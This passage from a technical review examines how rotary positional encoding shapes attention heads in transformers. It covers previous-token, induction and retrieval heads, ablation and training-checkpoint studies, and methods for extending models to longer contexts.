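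Li attributes the difference to how each encoding supplies position. With absolute embeddings, the vectors of adjacent positions are similar, so a nearly symmetric matrix can match them. With ALiBi, the QK matrix needs no positional structure. Li argues that with rotary encoding, the head builds its positional preference from rotations, which produce complex eigenvalues.

The last step doesn't follow from the algebra. In Wendler's hand-built rotary head, the queries and keys depend on a single entry of the residual stream, so $W_Q^\top W_K$ has only one nonzero entry, on its diagonal. This matrix has real eigenvalues and $D$ is 0, yet the head attends to the previous token.

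Li's measurements suggest another explanation. In the Pythia models, the strong previous-token heads stay near the random value of 0.61, while the median over all heads is 0.40 to 0.45. A head that attends by position relies on the component that all tokens share, so training may do little to change how its weights treat the other components. This would fit Gemma's head 0.7, where the queries are far more alike than the query matrix requires.

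The share of a head's weights in the imaginary parts $\mathrm{Im}(M_t)$ is a more direct measure of rotary position. Its correlation with the previous-token score is 0.42 to 0.53 in the three rotary models. As a control, Li computed the same share in the three models with absolute embeddings, using made-up coordinate pairs, and found no significant correlation.

### Induction heads and K-composition

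Li predicted that induction heads would have asymmetric QK matrices. In GPT-2 small, however, heads with higher induction scores tended to have more symmetric matrices (a correlation of −0.50 with asymmetry), while previous-token heads tended to have more asymmetric ones (0.47).

K-composition explains why. The previous-token head copies each token's identity to the next position, which accounts for the order of the two tokens. The induction head then compares the current token with these copies, so its query and key both carry token identity.

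Li measured K-composition between each induction head and every earlier head. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head 4.11 ranked first for all three induction heads tested. In Pythia-410m, head 5.2 ranked first for three induction heads, ahead of 127 to 175 others. So both models have the weights that K-composition needs, although GPT-2 has position vectors that allow pointers and Pythia's encoding doesn't supply such vectors. This doesn't rule out pointer-based heads elsewhere in GPT-2.

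A head can also depend on a small asymmetric part of a QK matrix that looks symmetric. Li removed the asymmetric part of the QK matrix from each head of GPT-2 small in turn. Doing this to induction head 5.1 raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the eigenvalue or symmetry measures predicted which heads would be sensitive to the removal.

### Removing the sine term

Li tested whether the models use the imaginary parts by setting them to zero in one head at a time and measuring the loss on induction, since correlations between weights and behaviour don't show this. In each rotary model, the largest effect came from one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores, as predicted. The table also converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives the right token.

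| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% | 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74% | 40% |

The figures show that this seriously damages induction but does not eliminate it, although Li writes that it does. By comparison, a model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. In Pythia-410m, removing the sine term also flattened the head's peak at the previous token, as in the one-pair example.

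Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. These included other strong previous-token heads, possibly because several heads do the same job. In Llama, the head with the highest previous-token score is in the first layer and had little effect. Li says this layer is too early to feed induction, but that can't be the whole reason, because the residual stream makes an early head's output available to every later layer.

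The ablation shows that these trained models depend on the imaginary parts in particular heads, but it can't establish that a rotary model has to use them.

### When the pattern appears in training

EleutherAI published checkpoints of the Pythia models saved throughout training. Li measured 22 checkpoints each of the 160-million and 410-million parameter models to see whether the pattern in the weights appears before the behaviour.

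All the heads started with random weights and no previous-token behaviour. In both models, the head that became the previous-token head placed an average of 0.37 of its attention on the previous token at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction and stronger K-composition appeared in the same period, between about 1 and 4 billion training tokens.

The imaginary share of this head's weights rose at the same time, from the lowest 4% of heads at step 512 to the highest 10% by step 1,000. There is no checkpoint between those steps, so the data can't show which change came first. But the head already gave the previous token over a third of its attention while its imaginary share was still among the lowest.

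Most other heads developed a low $D$ later. The median $D$ fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and to 0.453 in the other over the rest of training, which ended at about 300 billion tokens. The difference Li found in finished rotary models therefore developed mostly after the circuit was working.

Li had also asked in advance whether the weights could be used to predict which head would become the previous-token head, and they could not. A pattern that reliably identifies a type of head in a trained model may therefore reveal little about how that head formed.

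### Training with restrictions

Li trained small models while penalising these patterns to test whether a model needs them. The models had two attention layers with four heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence had its own random rule, which assigned a next token to every token. The next token followed the rule 90% of the time and was random otherwise. Because the rule changed with every sequence, the model had to find what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

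One penalty made the QK matrix at offset 0 symmetric. Another, used only in rotary models, removed the imaginary parts. The two penalties are independent because a rotary model's QK matrix at offset 0 contains only the real parts. Each row of the table gives the average number of training steps before induction formed, over five runs. The last two step counts were calculated from the reported ratios.

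| Encoding | Restriction | Steps | Compared with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | 600 | – |
| Absolute | Symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | None | 940 | – |
| Rotary | Symmetric QK matrix at offset 0 | about 1,560 | 1.66 times |
| Rotary | No imaginary parts | about 1,320 | about 1.4 times |

Every restricted model eventually learned the task as well as the unrestricted ones, and all had strong previous-token and induction heads. Several of Li's predictions were wrong. Removing the imaginary parts had a smaller effect than Li expected. Symmetry was the most harmful restriction for absolute embeddings, although Li had expected the reverse. It also slowed down the rotary models.

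Without imaginary parts, a rotary head gives offsets 1 and −1 the same score. It can still find the previous token if both score higher than offset 0, because the causal mask discards the later token. For instance, a head can combine a pair of frequency 1 and amplitude −1 with a pair of frequency 0.316 and amplitude 8. Its score is then

$$-\cos\delta + 8\cos(0.316\,\delta),$$

which is 7.00 at offset 0, 7.06 at offset 1 and 6.87 at offset 2. The peak is shallow, so the head needs long queries and keys to attend sharply. The trained models found a solution of this kind, with no sine term and a peak at the previous token.

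With absolute embeddings, a symmetric matrix gives the same score from position 6 to position 5 as from position 5 to position 6. The head must therefore score both neighbours above the current position, and the mask removes the later one. In a rotary model with the same restriction, the imaginary parts can still encode direction. The attention of its previous-token heads was indistinguishable from that of heads in unrestricted models.

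The delays show which solutions each encoding makes easier to find, but some of the delay comes from the penalty itself. In a companion note, Li reports that encouraging the symmetric solution instead of banning the asymmetric one slowed training by a factor of only 1.3.

These experiments show that the penalised weight patterns aren't necessary, but not whether K-composition is, because the restrictions changed only how a head could find the previous token and didn't block K-composition. Smeared keys come closer to testing whether K-composition is necessary, since they gave one-layer models induction without a separate previous-token head. The models with absolute encodings also developed previous-token heads, even though their position vectors offered another route to induction.

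### Induction with absolute and rotary encoding

Even without restrictions, Li's rotary models took about 57% longer to learn induction than the absolute ones. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between the two encodings in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer models on sequences of eight item–label pairs followed by an item to label. The items came from thousands of classes, so a model could either memorise each class's label or copy the label from the context. Testing on new classes, where memorised labels are useless, showed which the model had learned.

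Replacing absolute embeddings with rotary encoding markedly lowered accuracy on new classes. The first layer attended less to the previous token, and the induction head was less distinct. The accuracy gap was widest with simple training data, and sufficiently varied data could make up for it. Rotary encoding therefore made induction harder to learn in this setting but didn't prevent it. If induction is slow to form, the model may memorise instead, so the encoding can affect the final model as well as training speed.

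A rotary head can attend to an exact offset if its queries and keys share a component that is the same for every token, although Huang and colleagues suggest that rotation lacks the discrete cues about offsets that absolute embeddings provide. They drew their items and labels from distributions centred on zero, so the inputs have no such component unless the model adds one. Models with absolute embeddings don't need one. The missing component could explain the weak previous-token heads, and adding the same vector to every input could test this. Cheng and colleagues' proof that training can find a rotary previous-token head assumes such a shared vector.

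Across the runs, accuracy on new classes correlated with attention to the previous token in the first layer (0.72) and with induction-head strength in the second layer (0.61). Huang and colleagues disabled each kind of head in a version of the task with two types of input per label. Accuracy fell from 97% to 20% without the previous-token head and to 6% without the induction head.

A large rotary model can still learn the circuit. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes images and text, on 50 questions that required copying a label from two examples, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Disabling the five strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 65%, and disabling the five strongest induction heads lowered it to 58%.

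### Positional work in a single head

Encodings may also affect how many heads contribute to a task. Gu and colleagues examined this in their six-layer models, which had 16 heads per layer and were tested on outputting the distance between two trigger words. They set each head's output to zero in turn and measured the drop in test accuracy.

In the rotary model, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had almost no effect. This "single-head deposit pattern" also appeared in an eight-layer model, but not when a rotary model had to count trigger words instead.

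Gu and colleagues also report that the pattern was absent from the model without positional encoding. But that model scored only 3.5% on the distance task, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The model with absolute embeddings, which came second on that task, is a fairer comparison. Several of its early-layer heads mattered, so the computation was spread across more heads.

The researchers changed the rotary model in three ways to test the cause. When they added absolute embeddings at the input, the pattern disappeared from the first layer but returned in deeper ones. When they applied rotation to only one or two heads, the model did almost as well as when every head was rotated. Finally, they gave each head both a rotated and an unrotated part, using multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design from DeepSeek.

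| Model | Accuracy on distance | Accuracy on counting |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| MLA | 88.3% | 97.4% |
| No explicit encoding | 3.5% | 77.7% |

With MLA, no single head was essential, and the model did far better at counting. The distance results suggest that full rotation encourages the model to rely on one head, and that leaving part of each head unrotated reduces this reliance. But MLA also compresses the keys and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unrotated part.

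Gu and colleagues removed the position vectors from the residual stream at each layer and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. In the model with only absolute embeddings, removing the position vectors did more damage at every layer, but in the model that also used rotation, the difference disappeared after the second layer. Rotation therefore seems to have made the model stop relying on the position vectors in later layers.

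Gu and colleagues support their account with a proof that a small early advantage for one rotary head grows exponentially as the training signal passes back through the layers. The proof assumes a strong and consistent signal for that head. For ALiBi, they prove only that one can construct a batch of examples in which the corresponding signals cancel, not that they cancel in ordinary training.

It is also unclear whether language models concentrate their positional processing like this. Li's ablation found one dominant head for induction in each rotary model, but it also found one in GPT-2 small, which uses absolute embeddings. Removing the asymmetric part of that model's head 5.1 had 15 times the effect of doing the same to any other head. Gemma-7B, by contrast, has 39 heads that attend noticeably to the previous token. A model may need only one positional head for a task with a single distance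 to measure, but it has many uses for such heads in ordinary text.

### Swapping and removing rotations

Researchers can also change the rotations in a trained model without changing its weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, did this in ESM2-8M, a small protein sequence model that attends in both directions. When they hid a protein's first amino acid, the model usually predicted methionine, which proteins typically start with. One head in the last layer produced most of this effect by attending to the start token.

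Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid inside the protein instead and gave this head parts of the query from the first position. The model predicted methionine in 1% of cases when the head received only the first position's rotation, 34% when it received only the unrotated query, and 93% when it received both. The head therefore needed both the rotation and information that earlier layers had put into the query. Rotating the query further, as if the token were later in the sequence, made the preference for methionine rise and fall about every six tokens, which matches the fastest pair's wavelength of 6.3 tokens.

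Removing the rotation from the hidden token in any one layer left the prediction of methionine at the first position intact. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that a wrong rotation actively harms the prediction, while removing the rotation only takes away a helpful signal. But an unrotated query has the same rotation as a query at position 0, so it isn't neutral. If the model numbers the start token 0, an unrotated query at the first amino acid is off by only one position. This would also explain why a reduced version of the model, which kept only the essential components, predicted methionine at every internal position without rotation, as if every token stood next to the start token. With rotation, it predicted methionine at 41% of those positions.

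In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four vision transformers with rotary encodings and four with absolute embeddings. Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches, and the rotary models rotate half of the coordinate pairs by a patch's row and half by its column. Removing the row rotations reduced a probe's accuracy on the row to chance but left the column readable, and removing the column rotations did the reverse.

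Absolute embeddings enter the model only once, while rotary encoding acts in every layer, and the two kinds of model differed in how they recovered from a loss of position. In the absolute models, Mannes and colleagues found about 20 features in the residual stream that represented bands of rows or columns. When they deleted these features before the third of 12 layers, the later layers did not restore the lost spatial structure. When they removed all rotations from the first six layers of the rotary models, the last six rebuilt 50% to 71% of the structure.

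Most of these models also differ in training, but one model with absolute encodings and one with rotary encodings shared a training recipe and reached the same image classification accuracy. The absolute model had spatial structure from the first layer, while the rotary model built it up over several layers. Models with different encodings can therefore represent position differently and still perform equally well.

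Mannes and colleagues also tested a model trained with both absolute and rotary encodings. When they removed the rotations, a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position rose slightly, from 85.1% to 88.6%. However, the model's image classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The absolute embeddings kept position readable in the residual stream, but the later layers had learned to use the rotations.

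## What happens to these mechanisms on longer sequences?

A model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens may later have to process much longer ones. In a rotary head, more tokens then compete for attention, and the slower pairs rotate to angles that never occurred in training. The competition affects heads under any encoding. If the right token's logit is 5 higher than every other token's, that token gets 91% of the attention among 16 tokens but only 15% among 850. The effect of unfamiliar angles depends on which frequencies the head relies on.

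### Jumping by position and following letters

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, each number gives a distance to jump back, and the model must keep jumping until it reaches a letter. In "b n k 2 1 2", the last 2 leads to the other 2, which leads to "n". In the letter task, each token is a pair, and its second letter matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In "F5 C2 GC BG", the last pair leads to GC, which leads to the answer, C2.

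The researchers trained a separate 12-layer rotary model on each task, with one head per layer. Each sequence had 17 tokens and required one to four jumps.

The number model's layers move the answer forward, starting with the last jump, rather than starting at the end and jumping back. In the example, one layer copies "n" to the first 2, because that number points directly at a letter. A later layer attends from the last 2 to the first 2 and copies the "n". In one traced input, the final token attended to the right place for two layers before there was a letter to copy.

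A rotary model can follow relative pointers that are written out as tokens. A first-layer rotary head can't record the offset at which it attended, but here the text contains the offset, so the head only needs to turn a number into a query and carry a letter in its value.

At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform, so every head scored high on both the positional and the symbolic measure. By the time accuracy peaked, each head scored high on one measure and low on the other. The number model had positional heads for the jumps and symbolic heads that carried the answer through the remaining layers. It learned one-jump problems first and longer ones as more positional heads formed. The letter model had only symbolic heads and learned all four problem lengths at nearly the same time, when the last of these heads formed. This evidence comes from timing and attention patterns, not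 from disabling heads.

### How one rotary pair can do each task

Urrutia and colleagues show that a head with a single rotary pair can perform either kind of step. For a jump, every token has the same key, and the number $r$ has a query equal to that key turned back by $r$ steps. The logit is then

$$\cos\big((m-n-r)\,\theta\big),$$

which peaks at offset $r$. This is the same construction as a previous-token head, except that the attending token chooses the offset.

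For a letter match, the $A$ letters of the alphabet sit at equal angles $\omega = 2\pi/A$ around a circle. A key whose letter is $c$ places away from the one sought has the logit

$$\cos\big(c\,\omega + (m-n)\,\theta\big).$$

A correct match has $c = 0$. The frequency $\theta$ must be low, because otherwise rotation will align a wrong letter with the query.

The trained models used frequencies that fit these constructions. In the first four layers of the number model, the average frequency, weighted by each pair's contribution, was between 0.87 and 1. In the letter model, it was between 0.003 and 0.006 from the third layer onwards.

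### Discrepancy

To compare how the two constructions cope with length, the researchers define the discrepancy of a head: the largest gap between its highest and second-highest logits on any input of a given length. If the discrepancy is zero, the head always has at least two tokens tied for first place. For sequences of length $N$, they derive the bounds

$$\Delta_{\text{jump}} \le \min\Big\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}\Big\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{match}} \le 1-\cos(\omega - N\theta).$$

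The term $2\pi^2/N^2$ comes from a counting argument. If we divide the circle into $N$ equal arcs and mark the pair's angle after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $N$ steps, two of the $N+1$ marks must share an arc. Moving by the number of steps between them brings the pair's angle back to within $2\pi/N$ of where it started, so a token that many steps from the right one scores almost as high. If the right token is in the middle of the sequence, there may be no token that far away, so the constant should be up to four times larger, but the gap still shrinks with the square of the length.

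With the eight-letter alphabet and a frequency of 0.0027, taken from the trained letter model, the bounds are as follows.

| Length | Jump | Letter match |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Rotation causes all of the decline in the last column. If the frequency were zero, the bound for a letter match would be 0.29 at every length.

The bound for letter matching reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still worked at 850. Its heads have 64 rotary pairs, some rotating over 20 times more slowly than the one in the calculation, so they aren't limited in the same way as the construction. The theory correctly predicts which task fails first, but not the length at which a real model fails.

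### Accuracy on longer sequences

The researchers tested the prediction by adding tokens at the start of each sequence, which kept the answer and every step towards it at the same distances as in training. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, but the number model barely worked beyond its training length.

The distances didn't change, so the number model must have failed because of the extra tokens, not because it had to make unfamiliar jumps. For the same reason, the letter result shows that symbolic heads can ignore hundreds of distant tokens, but not that they can find a match hundreds of tokens away.

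The researchers also gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial language models with reasoning switched off. The table gives accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

| Length | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98%, 96% | 55%, 87% | 40%, 92% |
| 32 | 45%, 99% | 23%, 96% | 15%, 88% |
| 100 | 8%, 85% | 7%, 66% | 6%, 86% |
| 300 | 6%, 40% | 4%, 50% | 5%, 80% |

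The pattern agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. In this version, a longer sequence can also mean counting back much further. The researchers excluded models that scored below 85% on the letter task at length 16 but set no minimum for the number task, which favours the expected result. They also don't establish that these three models use rotary encoding.

### Retrieval heads

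Finding a fact thousands of tokens back is a more direct test of long-distance matching. Earlier work attributed this ability to retrieval heads, a small set of heads that copy a needed token from far back in the context. Unlike an induction head, a retrieval head attends to the answer to a question, whether or not the current token has appeared before. One head could do both, but *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) doesn't claim that the heads it studies do.

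Bayram hid the sentence "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random characters, in long passages from old books and asked each model for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of samples, its largest attention weight fell on the hidden passphrase when the model answered.

| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
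| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The counts don't support the hypothesis that a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming, but they can't isolate the effect of the base either. OLMo-2 and LLaMA-3.1 have the same base, yet OLMo-2 has nearly twice as many retrieval heads, so other differences between the models affect the count. All four models use rotary encoding, so comparing them can't show how many retrieval heads would form without it.

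Bayram then set the output of every retrieval head to zero in two of the models. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, and Qwen2.5's from 100% to 58%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads had no effect in either model.

The study also counted retrieval heads in OLMo-2 during training. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449, which Bayram describes as the abrupt formation of retrieval heads. However, about 100 heads already qualified at the earliest checkpoint, after 84 billion tokens, and only 81 to 95 qualified in tests of the finished model. The timing is uncertain because the count depends on the detection settings, but it clearly differs from that of induction heads in Pythia, which formed within the first 4 billion tokens.

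### Which rotary pairs retrieval needs

To find out which frequencies retrieval heads use, Bayram set some of the 128 dimensions to zero in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, using texts of 4,096 tokens.

| Dimensions removed per head | Accuracy without the slowest | Accuracy without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

Removing the 16 fastest-rotating dimensions had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the 16 slowest from the 30 strongest heads lowered passphrase-retrieval accuracy to 31%, and the loss was slightly larger at 8,192 tokens than at 4,096. This removal also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10%, compared with 0.9% in OLMo-2, so Qwen uses these dimensions for more than retrieving passphrases.

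Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on slow pairs because they encode long-range position, but their frequencies seem too low for that. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, the 16 slowest dimensions form eight pairs, and the fastest of these turns by only about 0.04 radians over 4,096 tokens. With so little rotation, these pairs can't distinguish positions well, but they are nearly ideal for comparing content. Setting them to zero removes this content as well as the rotation. Stopping the rotation while keeping the content would test Bayram's explanation.

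Accuracy fell in all five models that Bayram patched, but comparisons of the size of the loss are unreliable. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing slow dimensions from 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points, while removing them from all the retrieval heads lowered it by 97.5. In Mistral-7B, the control failed because the same change to other heads also damaged retrieval, leaving accuracy at 0% in one run and 58.5% in another. With a stricter method of identifying retrieval heads, the control left accuracy at 100%, and changing the retrieval heads reduced it to 0%.

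### Stretching the frequencies

The most common way to extend a trained rotary model to longer sequences is to slow its rotation, so that longer distances produce angles that occurred in training. YaRN, a widely used method, divides the frequencies of the slowest-rotating dimension pairs by the extension factor. It leaves the fastest pairs almost unchanged, so previous-token heads, which rely on those pairs, keep working.

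*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) argues that heads that compare content change more. For example, for a pair with frequency 0.001 and an exactly matching key 1,000 tokens from the query, doubling the context halves the angle from 1 radian to 0.5, which raises the match's score from 0.54 to 0.88. Scores for other tokens change by different amounts, but the model learned its weights with the old angles.

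Without further training, YaRN kept perplexity steady in tests at up to twice the training length. But the model retrieved information no better than one given only as much text as it was trained on. Steady perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model can use a longer context.

*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) replaces the uniform adjustment with one for each head. Every head learns its own frequencies and a factor that multiplies its logits and can grow with the length of the text. The factor counteracts the growing competition for attention, which affects heads differently. In Llama-3-8B, for example, a single factor can't suit both a late head that concentrates on one or two tokens however long the text is and a first-layer head that spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and covers more as the text grows.

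They extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only these frequencies and factors on 100 long texts. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | – | – |
| YaRN | 75.8 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE | 82.1 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

The average score on short benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 63.1. The drop was much larger for SmolLM-2-1.7B, whose RULER score at 8,000 tokens fell from 48.5 to 30.1. Further training also narrowed AdaRoPE's advantage over YaRN. When the researchers also adapted Llama's weights on 600 million tokens, AdaRoPE scored 69.1 at 64,000 tokens and YaRN scored 61.6.

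### Learning the frequencies from the start

LeRoPE (Karypis and colleagues) learns one set of frequencies during training and uses it in every head and layer. In models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, it consistently gave a slightly lower loss than standard rotary encoding. At the largest size, the standard model would need 3.4% more compute to reach the same loss.

The learned frequencies were similar across model sizes. Fast pairs stayed close to their usual frequencies, and most slow ones nearly stopped rotating, much as in p-RoPE. One pair became strongly positional, with a wavelength of about 2.2 times the training length. It lowered the scores of distant tokens, as Jonasson's rotary offset features do.

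This pair makes the model fragile beyond its training length. Its contribution to the logit follows half a sine wave that stays negative or close to zero throughout the training length and then becomes positive, so the pair increases attention to distant tokens it used to suppress. Without rescaling, LeRoPE therefore deteriorated faster than standard rotary encoding. Slowing only this pair prevented most of the damage, which is good evidence that it was the cause. With YaRN applied to all methods, LeRoPE had the highest average retrieval accuracy at every length tested, up to 32,000 tokens.

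Karypis and colleagues found that sharing frequencies across heads worked best, while Wang and colleagues found that it did worse. But Wang and colleagues also learned the scaling factors. In their 430-million-parameter model, the loss was 2.692 with standard rotary encoding, 2.683 with separate frequencies alone, 2.685 with shared frequencies and separate scaling factors, and 2.663 with both kept separate. Most of the gain therefore required the combination, which LeRoPE doesn't include. Partial rotary encoding reached 2.686 without any extra learned parameters.

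### Removing the rotation after training

Gelberg and colleagues go further by removing the rotation altogether, but only near the end of training. They compared three models trained for 16,000 steps on 16 billion tokens. One used rotary encoding throughout and one never used it. The third, which they call DroPE, used it for 14,000 steps and then trained without it for the last 2,000, at the original text length. DroPE matched the perplexity of the fully rotary model and did better than the model that never used rotation. It could also retrieve information from texts twice as long as any it had trained on. The researchers report similar benefits in existing models with up to 7 billion parameters.

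They explain why rotation helps early in training by looking at a model's first steps. Token embeddings start out small and nearly alike. Without an encoding, each head therefore spreads its attention almost evenly and outputs nearly the same vector at every position, so the next layer can barely tell positions apart either. They prove that this limits how strongly training can push a head towards a positional pattern. A rotary head, by contrast, can favour an offset even when all the tokens are identical. Consistent with this, they measured a stronger push towards attending to the current or previous token with rotary encoding at the start of training, especially in deeper layers.

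So a model may need rotation more to learn positional heads than to use them. After rotation is removed, the model can still recover order from the causal mask, but the perplexity and retrieval results don't show how it finds the previous token. Retraining is probably essential, since Mannes and colleagues badly damaged a trained vision model by removing its rotations without retraining it.

### Alternating layers with and without rotation

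A model can also use rotation in only some layers. In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed RNoPE, which alternates layers with and without rotation. According to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025), RNoPE's rotary layers use a sliding window, so each token in them can attend only to recent tokens, and the design markedly improves retrieval in very long contexts.

This division suits the K-composition algorithm. In the text about Mira Tolland, a rotary layer can copy the first "Mira" to "Tolland" because the two words are adjacent. A layer without rotation can then match the second "Mira" with that copy, and the match score is the same whether they are 14 tokens apart or 100,000. The window also keeps the rotary layers from comparing tokens further apart than in training, so no unfamiliar angles arise. Tokens still compete for attention in the unrotated layers, which compare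 each token with the whole text.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which unrotated layers acquire relative position from the local layers before them, which could let them prefer the more recent of two matches. One possible mechanism is that two tokens a few places apart attend to many of the same tokens in a local layer, so their vectors become more alike, and a later head can detect the similarity. Tokens far apart share no neighbours, so this signal would fade beyond the combined reach of the local layers. An earlier study by Puvvada and colleagues found no absolute position in the unrotated layers of such models, which is compatible with this result.

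The local layers don't have to use rotary encoding either. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) pairs layers that have no positional encoding with rotary, sliding-window or linear attention layers, and compares the combinations. Linear attention summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state.

### Which open-weight models use which design

Open-weight models differ in how they use rotary encoding. LLaMA-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 apply it in every layer and raise the base to at least 500,000. Gemma 3 also raises the base and combines local and global layers. Meta's Llama 4, from 2025, alternates layers with and without rotation. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* traces that choice to RNoPE.

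*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* describes a shift in the global layers of models that combine local and global attention. These layers used full rotation in Google's Gemma in 2024 and p-RoPE in Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, and most recently they have used no positional encoding. Designers have therefore been removing rotation from the layers that compare distant tokens, where it helps content matching least.
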